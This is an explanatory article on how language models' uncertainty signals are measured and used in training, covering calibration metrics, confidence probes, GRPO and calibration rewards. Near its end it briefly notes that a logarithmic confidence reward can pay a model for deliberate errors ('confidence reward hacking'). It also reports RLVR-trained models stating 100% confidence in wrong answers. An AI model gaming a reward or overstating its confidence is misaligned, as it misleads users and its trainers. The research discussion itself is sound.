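# Using a language model's uncertainty to guide its training and its dealings with users

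## Uncertainty signals and where they enter training

A large language model writes its answers one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one of them. A false date reads as fluently as a true one, so users cannot easily tell which answers to check. However, some signs tend to accompany errors. The probabilities may be spread over many tokens, ten runs of the same question may produce four different answers, or the model may state its confidence as 60% when asked. An "uncertainty signal" is any measurable sign of how likely the model is to be wrong, or of how unclear a request is to it.

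Engineers long used these signals mainly to grade finished output. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer methods that act on the signals, for instance by calling a search engine when confidence is low or by adjusting the reward during training. Training methods change the model itself, not only how it handles one answer. Whether the changed model is more reliable may depend on who is judging it. A developer may care most about the share of right answers, while a doctor reading a single answer needs its stated confidence to match the chance that it is right.

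### Four kinds of signal

Token probabilities cost almost nothing, since the model computes them anyway. The usual summary is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Averaging it over the answer gives one score. Not every company exposes these numbers to outsiders: *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models side by side, has a setting that greys out the providers that withhold them. A deeper problem is that the score depends on wording. "Oslo" and "It's Oslo" are the same answer, yet they compete for probability. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes this point and adds that such scores also vary with the length of the text.

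Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning rather than wording. The developer draws several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a version in which a second model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Two answers share a group if this model gives the inference more than 50% probability in both directions. With five samples, the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all agree, to 2.32 bits, when all differ. A split of three, one and one gives 1.37 bits.

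Drawing ten samples takes roughly ten times the computation of drawing one. Sampling also cannot distinguish a mistake the model makes every time from a fact it has learned well, because both have a semantic entropy of zero. Drawing more samples does not help, because sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged (Cai, Wang and colleagues, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, 2026). Low token probabilities sometimes reveal such a mistake, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines the two signals, still reports difficulty with errors that are both consistent and confident.

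Verbalized confidence is a confidence level that the model writes in its answer. It adds a few tokens and works through any interface. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, these written numbers usually matched accuracy better than how often an answer appeared among ten samples, often halving the error. One reason is that the sampled frequencies had become less reliable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) generally made the Llama-70B model's probabilities less trustworthy. By contrast, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which have had no such further training, are remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of their sampled answers, so training can evidently damage a useful uncertainty signal.

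Newer evidence on written confidence is less favorable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models with three formats for expressing confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If the three formats measured one underlying quantity, they should have ranked the questions similarly, but the rank correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the same model chose to pass on 26.8% of those questions. Under that scoring, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model with a real 90% chance should never pass. These models have at most 7 billion parameters,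 and larger ones may do better, although the prompt also mattered in the 2023 work.

The remaining signal comes from inside the network. A linear probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that takes the model's activations at one layer and outputs, say, the probability of an error. It needs access to the weights and a set of labelled examples. Once trained, it takes very little compute and can run before the model generates any text. However, it is hard to know what the probe has picked up. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly in all five model variants, but did little better than chance at predicting whether the corruption would make the final answer wrong. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to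 predict whether sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, in 9 of 11 cases, a probe at the earliest layer that seemed informative did no better than a classifier using only the question's words.

The four signals do not all measure the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between raw stated confidence and the probe's output, so a developer who trains on one signal cannot assume that the others will improve.

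### Why a model may be uncertain

A language model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, because the outcome is random, or because the question is ambiguous. "In what year did the first train run from Oslo to Bergen?" has a fixed answer. A model that hasn't learned it should look it up or decline to answer. "Will tomorrow's 8:05 train be late?" has no fixed answer yet. Even an excellent forecaster can give only a probability, so the model should give an honest one. "When is the next train?" can't be answered until the user says from where, however much the model knows about timetables, so the model should ask.

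Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge "epistemic" and uncertainty from irreducible randomness "aleatoric". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, where more data can't improve the forecast beyond 50%. The distinction is less clear than the terms suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed a probability down to either exactly 0 or exactly 1 but cannot tell which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under one standard definition, which measures disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero under another, which counts how many hypotheses remain. They treat underspecified requests separately, because asking what a vague question means can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

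A single uncertainty score does not reveal which of these causes is at work. One test is to clarify the question and measure again. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification cut Llama3-8B's uncertainty on ambiguous questions by 37%, and the drop was smallest where the model lacked knowledge. Asking the model to identify the cause itself works badly. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 650 cases in which the trouble was a missing document, an ambiguous request, or a problem too hard for the model. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, named the right cause 55% of the time. Llama-3-70B managed 41%, barely above the 38% it would have scored by answering "ambiguous" every time. It came close to doing that, recognizing 97% of the ambiguous cases and 2% of those beyond its ability.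 Those models are old by now, but the bias still matters because a model that wrongly attributes its uncertainty to ambiguity will ask users to clarify questions that were already clear.

### Judging a confidence level

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

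Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The model in this example is overconfident by ten points at both confidence levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each gap by the group's share of the answers. A lower ECE means better calibration. Half the answers here fall at each level, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

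The Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one 0.81, and the five at 50% contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 2.10, or 0.21 per answer. Lower is again better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.

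AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71.

Now let a second model give the same ten answers and state 60% every time, which is its average accuracy.

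| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this because it equals the squared calibration error (0.01 for the first model), minus a term for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.04), plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy (0.24). For the second model, whose confidence never varies, the first two terms are zero. AUROC measures separation but ignores calibration, so the first model's AUROC would still be 0.71 if it had said 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 50%.

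Something close to this happens with real models. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, converted to calibrated probabilities, with agreement among ten samples. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070. But in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 50%, and it separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well as agreement did. Its Brier score was also worse, 0.171 against 0.147, though always stating 28% would have scored about 0.202. A method that reports an improvement in ECE alone may therefore have taught its model little more than its average accuracy.

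### How reinforcement learning uses right and wrong answers

Many methods that train on uncertainty build on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. RLVR uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass tests. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous by using such rewards, without human examples of reasoning, to raise a model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

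That model learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of G complete answers, or rollouts (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1). The checker gives each a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

mean(r) = (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

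std(r) = √( Σ (rⱼ − mean(r))² / G )

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens in rollouts with positive advantage more probable and tokens in rollouts with negative advantage less probable. A cap on the change in any token's probability and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep each update small. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

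If two of eight rollouts are right and six are wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If six are right and two are wrong, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so in both cases an answer of the rarer kind moves the model more.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of over 215,000 problems. They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, which is highest when half the answers are right. So under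 ordinary GRPO, the model already learns most from prompts it answers inconsistently, even without an added uncertainty signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation does harm when the model's task is to state a probability. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group has two rollouts, one forecasting 70% and the other 90%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. When the event occurs, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher than the 70% forecast. When it does not, the 90% forecast scores 1.10 lower. The 70% forecast has the higher average reward, since 0.3 × 1.10 exceeds 0.7 × 0.25. The division erases the difference in size, because in a group of two the higher-scoring forecast always gets +1 and the other −1. The 90% forecast now gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 the other three, so training pushes the model towards it.

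Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified and measured this bias in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained the model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a given trait of a cell. The ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division, while the share of correct yes-or-no predictions was practically the same (67% and 68%). *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, drops the division for this reason, and notes that the distortion can also flatten forecasts instead of sharpening them. Whether a model's own next answer will be right is also a matter of chance from the model's side, so training it to state that chance can run into the same bias.

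### Where a signal can enter

A developer can bring uncertainty into training in four places. The most direct is the training target. The developer can measure how often the model gets a question right and train it to produce that figure, or use the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) to penalize confidence in wrong answers.

Uncertainty can also enter training through the reward. The reward can score the accuracy of the model's stated confidence as well as its answer, or it can favor confident or consistent answers without checking them. Where no checker exists, developers usually rely on a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score answers. Its scores are also uncertain, so some of the methods in the survey by Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty where the score is least certain. This reduces what the model under training gains by exploiting the network's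 mistakes.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a bonus that is the same for all rollouts of a prompt cancels out. A signal added to the reward is therefore useful only if it differs between good and bad answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that confidence scores with good overall calibration often fail to distinguish right and wrong answers to the same question, though they do identify hard questions.

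Such a score may still be useful for choosing training examples. There, the developer wants a measure of each question's difficulty to decide which prompts the model trains on, or how much weight each one carries. A simple version is to discard the groups in which all rollouts agree.

The last place an uncertainty signal can enter is the choice between answering, abstaining and asking the user. A fixed confidence threshold can make that choice without any training, but it is only as good as the confidence signal. Training the model to choose requires a reward that distinguishes the three actions, which the standard reward does not do. It gives 0 to "I don't know", a request for clarification and a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining or asking.

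## Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A developer needs questions with known answers to train a model to predict how often it is right. After training, the model can give its confidence on a new question in one pass, without repeated sampling. The model may learn to detect when it lacks knowledge, which would help on any subject, or it may learn which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, which would help only with those kinds.

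### Early experiments

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write a confidence level after its answer to an arithmetic question. They sorted simple problems, mostly addition and subtraction, into about a hundred types by operation, number of digits and number format. GPT-3 answered 100 questions of each type, and the percentage it got right became the target confidence level for every question of that type. If GPT-3 got 19 out of 100 right, they trained it to write "19%" after each of those answers, including the answers to easy questions.

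The trained model was then tested on new kinds of questions. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always stating the one confidence level that best suited the training questions. But on multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than that constant confidence level (0.155 against 0.153), and GPT-3's untrained token probabilities beat both (0.104).

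Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a 52-billion-parameter model answer each trivia question 30 times, and trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, the share of those answers that were right. Their AUROC for these predictions was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. On unfamiliar tasks, the predicted confidence was mostly too low. Adding arithmetic, programming and word-prediction tasks to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.75, even though the training included no GSM8K problems.

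*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of a model has to change for it to predict its own accuracy. It compared a probe on a frozen model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA generalized better to new question formats, and training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods based on prompting or sampling.

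Two of their other experiments help explain what such a predictor learns. In one, they kept the labels recording whether the model had been right but replaced its answers with wrong ones, so that only the question could help. This predictor did much worse than the full version but as well as the frozen probe, so part of the skill is recognizing hard questions. In the other experiment, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found something similar on a larger scale: a predictor trained on the records of many models outperformed models trained to predict their own correctness. These results suggest that training doesn't give a model private insight into its own knowledge, since such insight should have given it an advantage over other models.

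### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what the predictor learns by separating two quantities that usually go together. Suppose a multiple-choice question has M options and the model gives option j the probability pⱼ. The model's accuracy on that question is the probability it gives to the correct option:

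Acc = p(correct option)

Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

Con = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here H(p) is the entropy of the option probabilities, and log M is the highest value the entropy can take. Consistency is therefore 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute consistency without knowing the correct answer.

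Suppose a model answers a four-option question with the same wrong option 95% of the time and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other three. The entropy is 0.253 and log 4 is 1.386 (using natural logarithms), so consistency is 1 − 0.253/1.386 = 0.82. Accuracy is 0.05/3, or about 0.02.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on the correct option | 0.95 | 0.82 |
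| 95% on one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A predictor that can detect only consistency must give the same confidence in the first two cases. Squared-error training pushes that confidence towards the average accuracy of all questions that look alike. If the favored option is correct in 80% of such cases, the average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.76. That is reasonable for the group, but a user who receives a wrong answer also sees 76% and gets no warning. To do better, the predictor needs information about whether the favored option is correct.

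### What ten models learned

Yax and colleagues trained ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Their questions came from MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 exam questions in 14 subjects), MedMCQA (about 120,000 medical questions) and a set of 120,000 arithmetic problems they generated themselves. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five dataset variants in all.

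Each topic went entirely into either the training set or the test set. The medical test set, for example, consists of ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, and the other 18 subjects were used for training. The researchers tried 10,000 random divisions of each dataset and chose one that kept about 90% of the questions for training and gave the models similar accuracy on the training and test sets. Without similar accuracy, a predictor might have looked worse on the test set only because the questions there were harder or easier.

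The model reads the question, its options and an instruction to estimate its chance of being right, and it makes this estimate before answering. A LoRA adapter modifies the model, and a linear probe converts the final activations into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy on the question. The adapted model can no longer answer questions, so a developer would have to use the original model for answers and switch on the adapter only to estimate confidence.

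Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every dataset. However, the confidence before training was a number the model wrote, while the confidence after training came from a probe inside the network. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading a signal that the network already contained before training. The instruction-tuned models were also prompted in plain text instead of the chat format used in their instruction tuning, which may have lowered the starting correlation.

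Before this training, some models' stated confidence predicts their accuracy much better than others'. On trivia questions, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.272 for the stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B and 0.110 for a trained probe. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores are 0.120 and 0.103, so the probe was only slightly better than stated confidence.

When Yax and colleagues plotted the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B against its accuracy on the unseen medical topics, the points formed a U. Confidence was high and close to accuracy when the model gave the correct option a high probability, and slightly too low in the middle of the accuracy range. It was often high again when accuracy was near zero because the model reliably chose a wrong option. Confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

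Confidence also never fell below 25%, although accuracy was lower than that on many questions. A predictor that could detect only how consistently the model answers would behave the same way, because the model's accuracy is exactly 25% when it spreads its probability evenly over four options and higher on average when it concentrates on one, provided it does better than chance.

On four-option arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it gave low confidence even to errors it made consistently. On average across the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, but 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

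### Near and far from the training questions

Yax and colleagues propose that arithmetic is special because its test questions closely resemble the training questions. The test set contains multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set contains addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers as well as multiplication by longer ones. These arithmetic tasks are much closer to one another than ophthalmology is to anatomy or surgery. Alternatively, arithmetic might be special because the model can check a calculation in a way that it can't check a medical fact, but Yax and colleagues' explanation is simpler.

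To test this explanation, they evaluated every trained model on all five test sets. Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the medical and MMLU-Pro questions. If a model was trained on the medical or MMLU-Pro questions, its predictions tracked consistency on every test set, including arithmetic. So arithmetic questions alone are not enough to make a model's predictions track accuracy.

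The researchers then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions, using an embedding model, which converts texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. For each question they also calculated whether the trained confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency. Confidence moved from accuracy towards consistency as the distance grew. The correlation of 0.49 shows a clear trend, but distance by this measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between questions.

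The order in which the models learned supports the same conclusion. On the medical and MMLU-Pro data, confidence began to follow consistency early in training, on both training and test questions. With more passes through the data, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test questions. In this later stage, then, the models were mostly memorizing which training questions they got wrong. A developer who looked only at the training questions would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to recognize its confident errors.

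The probe sits at the end of the network, just before the answer probabilities, so its output may simply reflect how concentrated they are. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and confidence almost stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic. On the medical and MMLU-Pro questions, however, confidence followed consistency as much as before. Information about consistency is apparently available well before the model produces its answer, while a record of past performance seems to depend on later layers.

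Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, since the model draws on its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, like what an observer learns by watching someone take many tests. This fits the earlier finding that one model can learn to predict another's errors. It also fits *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), in which training on true correctness worked better than other methods, but the advantage disappeared when the subject changed.

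They also suggest that a model may be unable to detect errors it makes consistently, because it can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one. Their experiment supports this only for confidence given before an answer. Kapoor and colleagues' predictor, which could read the answer, did much better with the real answers than with the substituted ones, so checking a written answer may reveal errors that a prediction made beforehand misses.

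### How far the result extends

Yax and colleagues used small models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and stored their weights at 4-bit precision to save memory. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning first. The result could differ for larger models, open-ended questions, or models that reason before answering.

On multiple-choice questions, some of a model's consistency can come from a preference for certain answer positions rather than from what it knows. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that they chose option D too rarely, whatever answer appeared there. Their accuracy also fell when the options were reordered.

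Models also make consistent errors when they have no options to choose from. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that among models that had gone through post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant), 68.4% of confident errors were rigid, meaning that repeated sampling produced the same invented name.

A predictor trained on answers given without reasoning may mislead when the same model is allowed to reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning mode on and off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. A high probability on the answer's tokens could also predict a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

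### Evidence of better transfer

In some experiments, trained confidence carries over well to new subjects. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained very simple probes on six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations for trivia questions it went on to answer correctly, and separately for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's position along that direction is its confidence score.

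For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.83 on trivia, 0.88 on which country a city is in, and 0.77 on Olympic medals. On GSM8K it was 0.50, which is chance level, and none of the six models did much better.

They also compared the probe with an outside predictor that was given only the text of the question. This predictor could learn which questions were hard for the model, but it had no access to the model's state. It beat the probe for five of the six models on trivia, the training subject, but the probe did better for all six on cities and on the birth years of notable people. This is what one would expect if knowledge of past performance helps on questions similar to the training data, while a signal from the model's own state helps on a wider range of questions.

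We don't yet know whether that wider signal is anything more than consistency. The researchers took one answer per question and didn't measure how concentrated the alternatives were. A probe that detected only consistency could also have a high AUROC if consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used the consistency of a model's answers as the training signal. They sampled answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, recorded how often the most common answer appeared, and checked how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. If answers that appeared in all ten samples were right 70% of the time, the model learned to state about 70% confidence in them.

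The models wrote their confidence as a number both before and after training, which avoids the mismatch in Yax and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4.1-mini improved greatly on new questions from the three training datasets. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.61 to 0.05, and its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Much of the better calibration came from correcting for actual accuracy. Training on raw agreement instead gave an ECE of 0.31 and nearly the same AUROC. The model thus learns from agreement which answers to be more certain of, and from the correct answers in the training data what percentages to give them.

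That correction applies only to the training subjects, and the results on new subjects were more modest. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results after training on all three datasets. "Both tasks" means that training also included choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to get right.

| Test questions | AUROC before | Confidence only | Both tasks | ECE before | Confidence only | Both tasks |
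|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medical cases (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Legal reasoning (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Confidence separated right from wrong answers better on all three sets. Calibration improved on the medical and legal questions but became worse on common misconceptions, even with both tasks. The model's confidence is now more useful to a doctor or lawyer, but its average error of 15 points is still too large for them to rely on a single percentage.

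Training a model to compare two questions didn't by itself improve its written percentages, and training it to write percentages didn't reliably improve its comparisons. Training on both helped on all three sets, which suggests that varied training matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) supports this with probes. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of made-up answers, which is worse than chance. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present but lay in a different direction in the activations. In other tests, training on three datasets at once raised the AUROC on a held-out dataset by 0.23 to 0.42 for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models, but by at most about 0.05 for the much older GPT-2 models.

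A wider range of training answers may also help. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate confidence model on answers the main model gives at successive stages of its mathematics training. The confidence model also worked on factual questions, where it outperformed competing methods by a larger margin than on mathematics. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to give one confidence level before its reasoning and another after it, also reports better calibration on trivia and science questions outside its training data, though still with visible errors.

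Supervised confidence training now also prepares models for reinforcement learning, which can reward only the confidence levels a model produces. If a model writes 95% in every rollout, there are no other levels to compare that with. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore first uses supervised training to change which confidence levels the model tends to write, then rewards it for accurate ones.

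## Rewarding a correct answer together with an accurate confidence score

Supervised training gives a model confidence targets that developers worked out in advance. These targets go out of date during reinforcement learning because the model's accuracy keeps changing. A reward that compares each rollout's confidence with the correctness of its answer avoids this problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added this comparison to the usual reward for correct answers and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

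### Why the squared gap works

Some penalties for misplaced confidence encourage a model to exaggerate. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and its penalty is the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If it states 70%, the penalty is 0.30 when it is right and 0.70 when it is wrong, or 0.42 on average. If it states 100%, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.30 on average. If the penalty is the squared difference instead, the average is lower for stating 70% (0.21) than for stating 100% (0.30).

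The squared difference is the Brier score, the proper scoring rule that RLCR uses. The logarithm of the probability given to what happened is another such rule. If z is the outcome and q the stated confidence, the reward for a rollout is

R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer given with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong one earns −1. Any answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

To see what this reward encourages, let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

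E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so whatever answer the model gives, stating its real chance of being right earns the most. What remains is p², which grows with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and attaching an honest confidence to it. For p = 0.7:

| Stated confidence | Expected RLCR reward | Expected right-or-wrong reward |
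|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 |

RLCR still rewards greater accuracy, but the increase in reward depends on how often the model is already right. For a model that reports its confidence honestly, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Either improvement adds 0.10 to the expected RLVR reward. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive than RLVR to improve on questions it usually gets wrong.

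Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, provided that the reward for a correct answer is large enough. The logarithmic score has unbounded penalties, and training with a reward based on it can reward a model for deliberate errors. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking.

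### Training with missing evidence

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. In each rollout the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues trained it with GRPO, sampling 32 rollouts per prompt. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that can bias stated probabilities.

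One training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs for each of 20,000 questions. A third of the questions came with both necessary paragraphs, a third with one, and a third with neither, so the model often had to guess or rely on memory. The other training set contained 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers.

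"Beyond Binary Rewards" compares RLCR with the base model, with ordinary RLVR, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained as a classifier to read the RLVR model's solutions and predict whether they were right. The classifier is expensive because a developer has to train and run two large models. The table shows the results after training on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA test questions came with all the necessary evidence. "Other" is the average over six out-of-domain tests, including trivia, mathematics and science.

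| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA is 0.9 percentage points below RLVR's, well within the margin of error of about 3 points, but its confidence scores are far better. The RLVR model scores as a model would if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Its ECE equals its share of wrong answers on both sets of tests, and its AUROC is no better than chance. Both models named the wrong person when asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, but the RLVR model reported 100% confidence and the RLCR model reported 25%.

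RLCR's ECE varied widely around its out-of-domain average. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, but 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which RLCR got only 12% right. RLVR's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.88. On CommonsenseQA, an easy test of everyday reasoning, RLCR had an ECE of 0.30 and RLVR only 0.09. RLCR got 91% of those questions right, so its error must have come mostly from too little confidence. RLVR usually gave confidence scores near 100%, which produces little calibration error on an easy test.

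### Whether RLVR makes calibration worse

In the results above, ordinary RLVR worsened calibration out of domain, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but improved it on HotpotQA itself, where ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Researchers often state that ordinary RLVR damages calibration, but these results support that only out of domain. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports the same pattern in separate experiments with models trained on Big-Math.

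| Model and training data | Source | ECE near the training data | ECE out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Damani and colleagues | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | Damani and colleagues | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
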